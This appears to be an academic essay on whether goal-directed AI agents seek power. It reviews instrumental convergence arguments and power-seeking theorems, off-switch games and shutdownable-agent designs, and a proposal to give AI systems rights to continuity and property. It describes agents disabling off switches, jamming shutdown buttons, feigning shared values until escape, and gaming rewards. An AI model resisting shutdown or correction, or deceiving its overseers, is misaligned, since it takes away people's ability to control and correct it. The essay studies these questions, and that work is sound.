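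*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes criteria for biologists to use in the laboratory, including where a system's goal comes from. Under its criteria, a goal-directed system must steer itself towards states that keep it viable, which rules out goals assigned from outside and merely settling into equilibrium. A coding agent would fail this test however well its goal predicted its behaviour. But someone who thinks people can give a machine goals of its own has no reason to accept the criterion, so applying it won't resolve the dispute.

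The tests also can't tell us whether a goal is harmful. For MEG, this follows from the mathematics. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same if we multiply the utility function by any number except zero. The number can be negative, so

MEG_U(π) = MEG_−U(π).

A mouse that always runs away from cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it. A hospital robot that always chose the wrong one of two medicines would also score the same for patients' recovery as one that always chose the right one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. This would distinguish the two robots, but somebody would still have to decide that recovery is the good outcome.

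A test can help people look for a problem once they have decided what worries them. One worry is that systems that recommend online content may push people towards extreme views, because people with such views click more predictably. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks. This seemed to remove any incentive to change the user's opinions.

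Kenton and colleagues asked what would happen if people reacted differently to the recommendations. If engineers had built the user model from past clicks, as they often do, the model would change, and so would the recommendations that earn the most reward. The system would therefore adapt to how its recommendations influence people, which is what the intervention test detects. Engineers who consider that influence harmful could then look for a user model that doesn't depend on how people react to the recommendations.

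## Whether having goals leads to seeking power

Formal tests can help identify a system's goal, but they can't determine whether that goal is harmful. This limitation may matter less if the thesis of instrumental convergence is right, because agents with quite different goals, even harmless ones, would often have reason to do the same dangerous things. For example, a robot can't fetch your coffee after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

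The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued along these lines in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in 2012. At its strongest, the argument from agency to threat goes roughly like this:

1. A highly capable agent could have almost any final goal.
2. Whatever the goal is, the agent will usually do better if it keeps operating, has plenty of resources and faces no interference.
3. A capable agent will work this out and pursue these things.
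4. People can interfere with the agent, and they hold resources that it could use.
5. So it will tend to seek power at people's expense, unless its designers have given it a goal that prevents this.
6. Designers can't be confident that they have done so before they put the agent to work.
7. A sufficiently capable agent that seeks power is likely to get it, and people would then lose control.

Bostrom calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of a very intelligent system that calculates the digits of π. The system would use its intelligence to calculate more digits rather than deciding that the task is pointless and taking up art.

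The argument that having goals leads to seeking power is better than Wiener's warning about clever slaves, because it doesn't assume that the machine resents anyone. It also applies whether or not the machine is conscious, and even if an engineer typed in its goals.

### Wanting power and pursuing it

The second premise supports the third less strongly than it seems to. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on how useful it would be, what it would take to get it, and how likely the attempt is to fail.

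Some people reply that a superintelligent machine would see only small drawbacks to acquiring power. Gallow answers that a drawback is something you don't want, so we can't know how small the drawbacks are without knowing what the machine wants. This is only partly right, because a more capable agent is less likely to fail, whatever it wants. But if it cares about the people it would have to push aside, being more capable doesn't make it mind pushing them aside any less.

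An agent may also seek some power without pursuing it to an extreme. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Very few of the people who would like more money want to rule the world. Thorstad argues that to conclude that humanity would permanently lose control, we would have to show that many agents would pursue power to that extreme. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without destroying every rival state if they care even modestly about the people who live in those states.

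*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that these scenarios imagine an agent with one overriding goal, whereas real agents have to balance several. Someone trying to lose weight, for example, eats without restraint when very hungry but remembers the diet when less hungry. The paper argues that a superintelligence would need this kind of balance too, because it helps an agent cope with an unpredictable world. But having several goals is not enough to make an agent safe. A machine that wants to make both paperclips and staples still has reason to take the steel that people use. A goal that gives some weight to people would restrain it.

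### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put the argument on a mathematical footing. A small example contains most of the idea. An agent can move to a state called Off, where it stays for ever, or to a hub. From the hub it can move on to A, B or C and stay there:

Start → Off

Start → Hub → A, B or C

Suppose that the agent cares only about where it ends up, and that we know nothing about its preferences. We draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have no chance of happening. The highest reward is equally likely to land on any of the four. The agent goes to the hub unless it lands on Off, so

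P(hub) = 3/4.

The theorem doesn't depend on independent draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. Off gets the highest reward in six of them, and the other 18 favour the hub. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements like these when they say that "most" reward functions favour an option. Their proof covers cases when one choice leads to a set of possible futures that contains a copy of the set another choice leads to. Under certain conditions, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards then favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

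They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average, over a range of possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If rewards are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. (It's a coincidence that this matches the probability above.) So the choice that is best for most goals also gives the agent more power.

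Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of movement but vary the scoring. Avoiding the ghosts is best under most scoring rules, even though most of those rules are nothing like the real game's. This is because a dead player is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a living one can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

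The proof has some important limits:

- It assumes that the agent always chooses optimally, in a world with a finite number of states that it can fully observe. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later relaxed the assumption of optimal choice in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which covers a wide range of ways to make decisions.
- It counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, which makes some arrangements more likely than others.
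- The small example contains no people. Off is just a place that the agent can decline to enter. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and they say that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power means taking it from someone else.

The theorem shows that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals in a certain class of problems, but not that any particular machine will avoid shutdown, let alone fight people to do so.

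### Nobody picks goals at random

The most obvious objection is that developers don't choose an agent's goals at random. Thorstad imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more rearrangements that favour a crime, but it wouldn't make him more likely to have such values.

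Defenders can reply that training often goes wrong. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, developers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It came to value collecting keys as well, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. In another, developers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see the dry ones. If we can't predict how a goal will go wrong, it may be reasonable to treat the faulty part as randomly drawn, which would make the theorem relevant again.

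Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, a language model already well behind the best when he wrote, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models can understand what people mean by a badly worded goal, but much weaker evidence of how they behave. A model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does many steps into a real task, when nobody has asked it about ethics.

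Thorstad's other main objection is that the result depends on how we count states. Suppose we replace the Off state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, that the agent can never leave. In the small example, we could give the switched-off machine a choice of seven screen colours. Seven of the ten end states would then be off states, so seven draws in ten would favour switching off. If the theorem predicts real behaviour, we can make machines safe by adding colours. But we can't predict what an agent will do just by counting states if a sensible agent wouldn't care about the colours.

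It's hard to see how a defender could accept the first option. The better reply is that we should count only differences agents are likely to care about, and that there are many more of those outside Dreamland than in it. This is plausible, but it requires judging what agents care about, which the counting was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Random goals without a wish to survive

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what we could then predict about its choices. He finds that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance and acts that allow more choices later on. In many decisions, it is also more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or better technology.

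Despite the apparent contradiction with the theorem, Gallow would also expect Sia to choose the hub, since it allows more choices later. But he denies that this amounts to a wish to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same two options again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette. If Sia has random desires and commits to a plan at the start, she is much more likely to play, all else being equal.

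Gallow's example shows that the connection depends on the situation, which is all he needs it to show. One could fairly object that few real decisions are like it, since an agent normally has more choices if it stays in operation than if it is dead or switched off. Gallow also points out that "more likely" need not mean "likely". If you ask people to pick a number up to a billion, more of them will pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will pick either.

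Even the tendency to keep one's desires is open to dispute. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent isn't irrational for abandoning a goal. Someone who stops wanting to be a concert pianist, for example, is not making a mistake when she skips her practice. That seems right once her desire has changed, but beforehand she can foresee that losing it would mean no concerts, and this gives her some reason to protect it. Gallow's result is about the choice she makes before the change.

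### When nobody can say which option has more power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving agent can do nothing, as a destroyed one must, or do something else. If a position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as a large supply of money or computing power might, an agent that cares about outcomes at all is almost certain to prefer it.

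Gallow objects that saying power is useful for achieving goals is close to a tautology, like saying free birthday candles are useful. Tarsney replies that the claim has implications for behaviour, because an agent that prefers a more powerful position may take a risk to get it.

The trouble is that real options usually involve trade-offs. Suppose a friend is about to pick one of four restaurants at random, and you can influence the choice. You can veto one restaurant, which leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/3. Or you can promote one, which gives it a chance of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. Your chance of a good dinner depends on how fussy you are:

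| Your taste | Veto one | Promote one |
|---|---|---|
| You like every restaurant except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| You like only one restaurant | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easy-going eater should take the veto, and a fussy one should promote a favourite. Unless we know something about the eater, we can't say which option gives "more power" in a way that predicts the choice. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we know nothing about. In many situations, then, we can't use instrumental convergence to predict what an agent will choose.

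He answers his own objection by arguing that the problem largely disappears at the highest levels of power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have no reason to prefer a different position, except that reaching this one might require giving up too much. Nearly complete power would be nearly as attractive. So the argument is more informative about a machine with a good chance of taking over than about one that has to live among many powerful rivals.

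This answer works, but it makes the argument depend on what a particular machine could achieve, which we can't learn from the fact that it has goals. Tarsney also notes that one agent can gain power without another losing it. If a group of friends would all accept any pizza topping that any one of them suggests, each of them has complete power over the pizza. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

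### Small goals and rules

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who takes these risks seriously, has pointed out that an agent's goals may be small in scale or consist of rules. You could slightly increase your chance of getting a coffee by ordering ten, but you order one, partly to save money and partly because you want a coffee rather than the greatest possible certainty of having one. Similarly, an agent that wants to follow its instructions, or never to move money without a signature, may have nothing to gain from more power.

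Turner and colleagues mention a well-known example in which a seemingly modest goal leads an agent to seek power. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and turned the whole planet into computers to do it. Ngo replies that we don't simply give a machine a goal. If an agent could only think about problems during its training, it may have learned to solve them by thinking, not by any means available.

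This is a good reply, but it doesn't address what happens when the agent gets new abilities. Ngo himself thinks goals can grow in scope. People evolved in small groups, but some now try to influence the whole world, or what happens centuries after their deaths. Companies also have reasons to build agents with broader aims, since a machine that could run a business for years would be worth more than one that could only answer email.

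Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it. These possibilities roughly cancel out, so the usefulness of power could still make the agent more likely to seek it. But developers can deliberately train an agent to avoid seeking power. Experiments would have to show whether this works, and whether a language model's goals are coherent enough for the argument that goals lead to seeking power to apply to it.

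### What the argument needs besides agency

The objections don't refute the idea that power is useful. They show that several other things have to be true before an agent's goals give it a reason to take power from people:

- **Wide-ranging goals.** The agent must want something that it could get more of by having more power, and no other goal or rule must hold it back. Gallow gives the example of an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would just keep you waiting.
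- **A long horizon.** Acquiring power usually takes time and pays off later. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now, or spend two steps gaining power and then have a reward of 3. If each step of delay halves the value of a reward, the later one is worth only 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and it isn't worth waiting for. If each step takes off just a tenth, it is worth 3 × 0.9² = 2.43.
- **Great capability.** The agent has to find a plan that would work against people who are trying to stop it, and then carry it out.
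- **Opportunity.** It needs access to money, computers or other people's systems, and a good enough chance of success. If its present position is worth 0.6 to it, a more powerful one is worth 0.9 and failure is worth nothing, it should take the gamble only if its chance of success is above 0.6/0.9, or two in three.

Neither minimal nor intentional agency guarantees any of these.

| Condition | Minimal agency: a sponge larva | Intentional agency: a dog | A coding agent |
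|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ranging goals | No: it looks for one place to anchor | No: it wants its ball | Depends on its training and instructions |
| Long horizon | No: it can respond to light as it swims | No: it wants the ball now | Depends on the task |
| Great capability | No | No: it can't plan against its owner for long | Depends on the model and its tools |
| Opportunity | No | Little: its owner controls the door and the food | Depends on what people let it access |

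Intentional agency brings a system one step closer to seeking power, because an agent with beliefs and desires can, in principle, represent the off switch as an obstacle to something it wants. A minimal agent can't reason this way, but it could still learn to avoid the switch. If its developers rewarded it only for finishing tasks, runs that someone cut short would earn nothing, so training might favour whatever behaviour kept it running.

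An agent can also have beliefs, desires and even great intelligence while lacking the other conditions. For example, Thorstad is plainly an intentional agent who wants to be paid every month, but his employer doesn't need to guard against him trying to seize power.

People who build a machine have a good deal of influence over all four conditions. They can give it a narrow task with a deadline, choose a less capable model, or make it ask before it spends money. They can also try to design it to accept being switched off, so that keeping it under control wouldn't depend on its being weak.

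## Models of agents that accept human control

If a machine could, even in principle, have beliefs, pursue its goals well, and leave its off switch alone because of those goals, then being an agent isn't enough to make something a threat to human control. A kind neighbour shows that an agent can be harmless, but not that an agent would let people switch it off. Researchers have proposed several models of agents that would accept human control, and each depends on assumptions that a real machine might not meet.

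### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. When considering an action, the robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

For example, a household robot is thinking of throwing out a box of old papers. There is an 80% chance that its owner would be glad of the space, which we can value at +10, and a 20% chance that the papers matter to her, which makes throwing them out worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is

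0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If it waits, and the owner always judges correctly, she stops it only when the papers matter:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

So the robot does better by its own standards if the switch works. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot like this never loses by deferring to a human who judges correctly, and gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. It gains because it learns something about the papers from the owner's decision. If the switch went off at random half the time, the robot would learn nothing from it, and waiting would be worth only 2.

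Real owners make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the papers matter or not, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e.

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
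|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its action is right gains nothing by deferring to an owner with perfect judgment, and expects to lose something if the owner ever errs. It therefore has a reason to disable its off switch, even if its certainty is mistaken. If the owner is wrong one time in ten, the robot leaves the switch alone when it is 80% confident that its action is right and bypasses it when it is 99% confident. It has the same goal and is equally an agent in both cases.

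Later work supports this result without the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives a rule that covers any pattern of beliefs and errors and requires only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when the human is fallible, only an uncertain robot will leave its switch alone. But uncertainty alone isn't enough, as the table shows.

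### When the robot stops asking

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible about what its owner wants, because it then wouldn't know what to suggest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence warrants makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many options. In some cases, nobody would want the robot to defer. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

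A more serious problem is that the robot may have sources of information other than its owner. Suppose it can read the papers itself, and its judgement is then wrong 5% of the time while hers is wrong 10% of the time. Relying on its own check is worth 8 − 12 × 0.05 = 7.4, and relying on her is worth 6.8. Once it had read the papers and decided they were rubbish, it would be almost 99% sure and would no longer want to risk her mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide.

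*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that an agent's deference depends on where else it can get information, as well as on how well its confidence matches the facts. It also cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues, who showed that a robot can sometimes serve a fallible person better by working out what she wants than by doing exactly what she says. This benefits her if the robot is right about what she wants, but it also means that improving the robot's understanding of people can weaken its reason to obey them.

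*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two further doubts. First, an agent may not value learning at all. The standard result that free information never hurts on average applies to agents that maximise expected value, and an agent that is especially averse to risk may not do that. Second, an agent that does value learning may still not learn what we prefer. If the owner switches the robot off because it's noisy, for example, the robot learns nothing about the papers.

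The game also assumes that the robot wants what is best for its owner. A robot that only wanted to collect dust would learn from the switch that she wanted it to stop, but it wouldn't care.

### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an agent that is meant to shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently (Thorstad, 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). The agent needn't care about people or be unsure of its goals.

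Thornley proved that it is hard to design an agent that leaves its shutdown button to humans, given some standard assumptions about rational choice and assuming the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. The agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and will press the button itself if it prefers what happens after the press.

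Making the agent indifferent is a fragile solution. If you are indifferent between tea and coffee, a free biscuit with the tea will make you choose tea. But someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician may still be torn after the law firm adds a pound to its offer. She has a gap in her preferences rather than indifference between the two careers. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have such gaps between futures of different lengths. "POST" stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down.

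Suppose an agent will collect 5 coins if it runs for one hour and 9 if it runs for two, and each is equally likely. By giving up one coin, it can jam the button and raise its chance of a second hour to 90%. An ordinary coin-collector compares

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 7 with 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.6,

and jams the button. Thornley's agent compares the options one length at a time. Jamming the button would leave it with 4 coins instead of 5 in a one-hour run, and 8 instead of 9 in a two-hour run, so it leaves the button alone. He proves that, with some further conditions, POST leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. If jamming the button were free, the agent would have no reason either way, so the argument needs resistance to cost at least a little, as it usually would.

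In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) developed a way to train such agents. Their method penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, so it learns to vary the length at random while performing well at each length. According to Thorstad, agents trained this way in small simulated grids scored close to the maximum for both randomness and performance.

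His main objection is that this makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button that prolongs the game and collect 100. An agent that chooses between the two lengths at random averages 50.5 coins, about half of what it could get. On the measure that Cullen and colleagues use, which compares an agent with the best possible performance at each length, it still gets full marks:

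0.5 × (1/1) + 0.5 × (100/100) = 1.

Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying your taxes. The argument is that you'll be better off with the money whether or not you go to jail, so you shouldn't pay. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores how its choices affect how long it runs.

Some of that loss comes with the safety designers want, since they worry about agents that keep themselves running to collect more coins. The objection is more convincing when running longer is harmless. For example, a care robot might not spend a minute charging its battery if its training treated a flat battery as another shutdown. Designers could try to limit the lack of preference to shutdowns by people, but the robot would then have to learn to tell these from other shutdowns.

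Thorstad also doubts that we need such an unusual agent. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running might still stop when asked, either because it takes the request as a sign that something is wrong or because it cares what people want. He thinks it's a big step from an agent that doesn't always do what we want to one that causes a catastrophe despite an emphatic warning.

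That is a fair reply about catastrophes, but it assumes that the agent cares about people, an assumption Thornley was trying to avoid. It also does less to rule out small conflicts, such as a coding agent that ignores a request to stop because it has nearly finished. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines Thornley's approach with the off-switch game. The two could complement each other, since uncertainty gives an agent a reason to listen, and having no preference about how long it runs removes a reason to resist shutdown once it is sure.

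### Supervision and written goals

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued that a self-driving car exercises a limited kind of agency. It pursues a goal using representations of the road and follows traffic rules, but only in one domain and under the supervision of people who can stop it or take over. Similarly, a learner driver is plainly an agent even though her instructor has a second brake pedal and is still in control.

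Nyholm mainly asked who is responsible when such a car hurts someone, and he pointed to the people who supervise and maintain it. His account shows that agency and supervision are compatible, but it doesn't explain why a more capable machine would accept supervision. The learner could cut the cable to the second brake. She doesn't because she wants to learn and doesn't want to crash, so the arrangement depends on her goals after all.

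Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini thought that language models make it easier to give a machine the right goals. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), they considered agents that store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In reinforcement learning, designers have to turn what they want into a numerical reward, and the system may still learn to pursue something else. With a language model agent, designers can state the goal in words and rely on the model's understanding of language to fill in what they left out. People can also read the agent's plans and object before it carries them out.

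Wiener's bottle factory shows why this is attractive. A language model told to maximise production would probably understand that the owner wants to sell the bottles. But it could understand this without wanting what the owner wants, and it may have goals besides the written one. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, observes that a language model has to interpret its safety instructions and weigh them against everything else it has learned. The instructions don't constrain it mechanically, as brakes constrain a lift. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, which brings back the problem of choosing the right reward.

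The readable plans may also be less reliable than they look. Sekatskaya reports that researchers who train models to reason about written safety rules acknowledge that rewarding the reasoning itself may favour reasoning that deceives its readers. A plan in plain English is still easier to check than a list of a billion numbers, but checking it helps only if the agent follows the plan, so the case for language agents is strongest where the text drives what they do.

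### Self-control instead of obedience

All these proposals try to make the agent accept what people decide. Chai and Railton think this is the wrong aim, because people can have dangerous or malicious purposes. People wouldn't lose control of a perfectly obedient agent, but they could easily misuse it. The off-switch robot has the same problem, because a cruel owner wouldn't stop it from doing something cruel for her.

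Chai and Railton compare controlling AI agents to raising children. A child who always did what adults told her wouldn't be safe, because some adults are mistaken or abusive. From about age three or four, children in a range of cultures begin to resist requests they see as harmful or unfair. Children also need to behave well when nobody is watching. Chai and Railton argue that AI agents likewise need some judgement of their own, and that controlling them should include teaching them to control themselves. The principles they have in mind restrict harm, coercion and deception, and favour cooperation and respect for basic rights. Rules alone wouldn't be enough, because applying a principle to a new situation takes practice.

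An agent can refuse some orders and still have an off switch, because refusing to help with a robbery and stopping when asked both mean not acting. A surgeon can refuse to perform an operation she thinks is wrong and still leave the operating theatre when the hospital suspends her. Refusing to do harm and accepting the off switch conflict when stopping would cause harm, for instance when a robber wants to switch off a robot security guard. Designers then have to decide who may use the switch.

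Chai and Railton use social contract theory to explain why a machine would keep to these principles. The theory holds that nearly everyone can be better off if all accept limits on what they do to one another. Most agents need security and resources to pursue their goals, so a superintelligent machine that tried to dominate everyone would threaten other AI agents as well as people, and all of them would have a reason to stop it. Chai and Railton cite research in which AI agents learned to cooperate and share resources without anyone programming those norms into them.

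Chai and Railton use the reasoning behind instrumental convergence to argue for peace, since an agent that wants to protect its resources has a reason to want limits on its rivals. But the argument works best when no agent is strong enough to win. A machine that could defeat all the others wouldn't need their restraint, and several machines could keep the peace among themselves while pushing people aside. Chai and Railton raise this second possibility themselves. They also acknowledge that humans evolved to be sociable over a very long time, while AI agents have no such history, and that research on training AI to respond to ethical considerations has barely begun.

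Law might provide some of the restraint that evolution did not give AI agents. Companies are already artificial agents in a sense, and courts fine them or break them up without assuming they feel guilt. Chai and Railton suggest that people could limit an AI agent's resources or freedom when it breaks a rule, and that this would work because a penalty can set back an agent's goals. People would first have to identify which agent broke the rule. This could be hard because a coding agent may run partly on distant servers and hand work to other agents, and its developer may replace it the following week.

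### Rights in exchange for restraint

Sekatskaya thinks that controlling an intelligent machine amounts to telling it to adopt our values or be destroyed. She argues that this works only if the machine values its own continuation and its designers keep a permanent advantage in knowledge and physical power. She believes that current language models already meet the first condition in a functional sense, because they act to protect their continuation whether or not they feel fear. She expects the second to fail as machines become faster and more intelligent than people. A machine in this position would have good reason to pretend to share our values until it could escape.

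Sekatskaya doesn't expect an enforceable worldwide ban on superintelligence either, so she proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract". It would begin with two legal rights for AI systems that qualify as agents:

- **Continuity:** deleting such a system would be a crime.
- **Property:** the system would own its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and the computing resources it needs to exist.

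In return, these systems would obey the law, pay taxes and be liable for what they do. Society would extend the rights gradually as each side showed that it could be trusted. Sekatskaya accepts that nothing can guarantee peace, but she thinks a secure machine would have little reason to attack people, because war would endanger its power supply and chip factories, and other machines would help to stop it.

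Rights could give an agent less reason to seize power. The agent in the earlier example values its present position at 0.6 and a more powerful one at 0.9, so it should gamble on power only if its chance of success is above two in three. If legal protection raised the value of its present position to 0.8, it would need a chance above 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. However, owning computers that nobody may take away could also make an attempt more likely to succeed, and the contract is dangerous if this effect outweighs the first.

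The argument also depends on treating all control as coercion. The off-switch robot and Thornley's agent both accept control without being threatened. The robot prefers that its owner be able to stop it, and Thornley's agent won't give anything up to keep running. Sekatskaya could reply that training only teaches a machine to act like these agents. But if a machine could pretend to accept control without our being able to tell, it could pretend to accept the contract too. She says the law should judge machines by their behaviour, as it judges people, yet she rejects good behaviour in tests as evidence that a machine is safe.

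A mistake under the contract would be harder to correct than a mistake under the present system. Designers who wrongly keep an off switch on a trustworthy machine may treat it unjustly, but they can remove the switch later. They may be unable to restore a switch they wrongly gave up. Copying makes this worse, because a machine could make a million copies of itself, each with a right not to be deleted. Sekatskaya leaves the question of how to count copies to public debate, but a government would have to answer it before granting any machine that right.

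### Building something that isn't an agent

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues propose avoiding the problem by not building powerful agents. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would produce theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. For example, it could estimate the chance that a drug damages the liver, but it would have no goal about whether anyone takes the drug. Like the off-switch robot, it would keep track of its own uncertainty, but unlike the robot, it would have no plan that a person might need to interrupt.

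This would remove one way humans could lose control of a system, but people could still misuse it. A system that can explain how to cure a disease may also be able to explain how to spread one.

The usual objection to building AI only as a tool is that people will turn a useful tool into an agent. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that a tool has to wait for someone to read its advice and carry it out, so a competitor that lets its AI act will be faster. It also argues that an agent can learn more because it can choose what to look at and what to try.

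Turning a passive system into an agent may not be difficult. Someone could ask the system which step would be most likely to achieve a goal, have a program carry out that step, report the result to the system, and ask again. Roughly this kind of loop turns a language model into a coding agent. Sekatskaya notes that developers deliberately made most public language models passive and are now undoing this by connecting models to systems that run continuously.

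The reply doesn't show that a Scientist AI would be dangerous if people left it as it was. It shows that building one wouldn't stop others from building agents, and Bengio and colleagues plan for that. They suggest using the system as a guardrail, which would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if the chance is too high. Setting the limit would be hard. If the guardrail allowed any action with up to a 0.1% chance of serious harm, an agent that took 1,000 independent actions at that limit would have a

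1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of causing serious harm at least once. The guardrail would therefore have to assess whole plans as well as single steps.

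## Controlled experiments on language models

If a machine's willingness to be switched off depends on its goals, it matters whether current machines have goals. Researchers can test whether a language model has a goal by checking whether that goal predicts the model's behaviour better than other explanations, such as lack of ability, random error, a habit from training or unclear instructions.

### Ability and effort

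A student who fails an exam may not have known the answers, or may not have tried. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these possibilities for language models. They think that earlier measures, including MEG, mix them up. On their definition, a model is goal-directed to the extent that it uses the abilities it has to reach the goal it was given:

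GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the model's average result, R₀ is what random choices would achieve, and R* is what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities.

To estimate R*, the researchers tested the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. Averaging n readings of a block of height h reduces the typical error to 0.1h/√n, so for a 9 cm block it falls from 0.9 cm after one reading to 0.3 cm after nine. The researchers also asked each model to find only the height of one block, then used its errors to simulate the towers it would build if it always measured that carefully.

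Suppose random choices give a 15 cm tower on average, and the model measures well enough to build one of 16.8 cm. If it builds a 16.2 cm tower, it scores 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measured less well and could reach only 16.2 cm would score 1 if it reached that height.

The other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the hardest versions, the program replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted the model with a passage from Wikipedia.

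Most of the eight models were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then continued the task without doing so.

The shortfall looks larger or smaller depending on which results are emphasized. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, reports that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and calls the measure mostly saturated. If models from early 2025 were already that close to the maximum, we can't use these tasks to find out whether later ones are more goal-directed.

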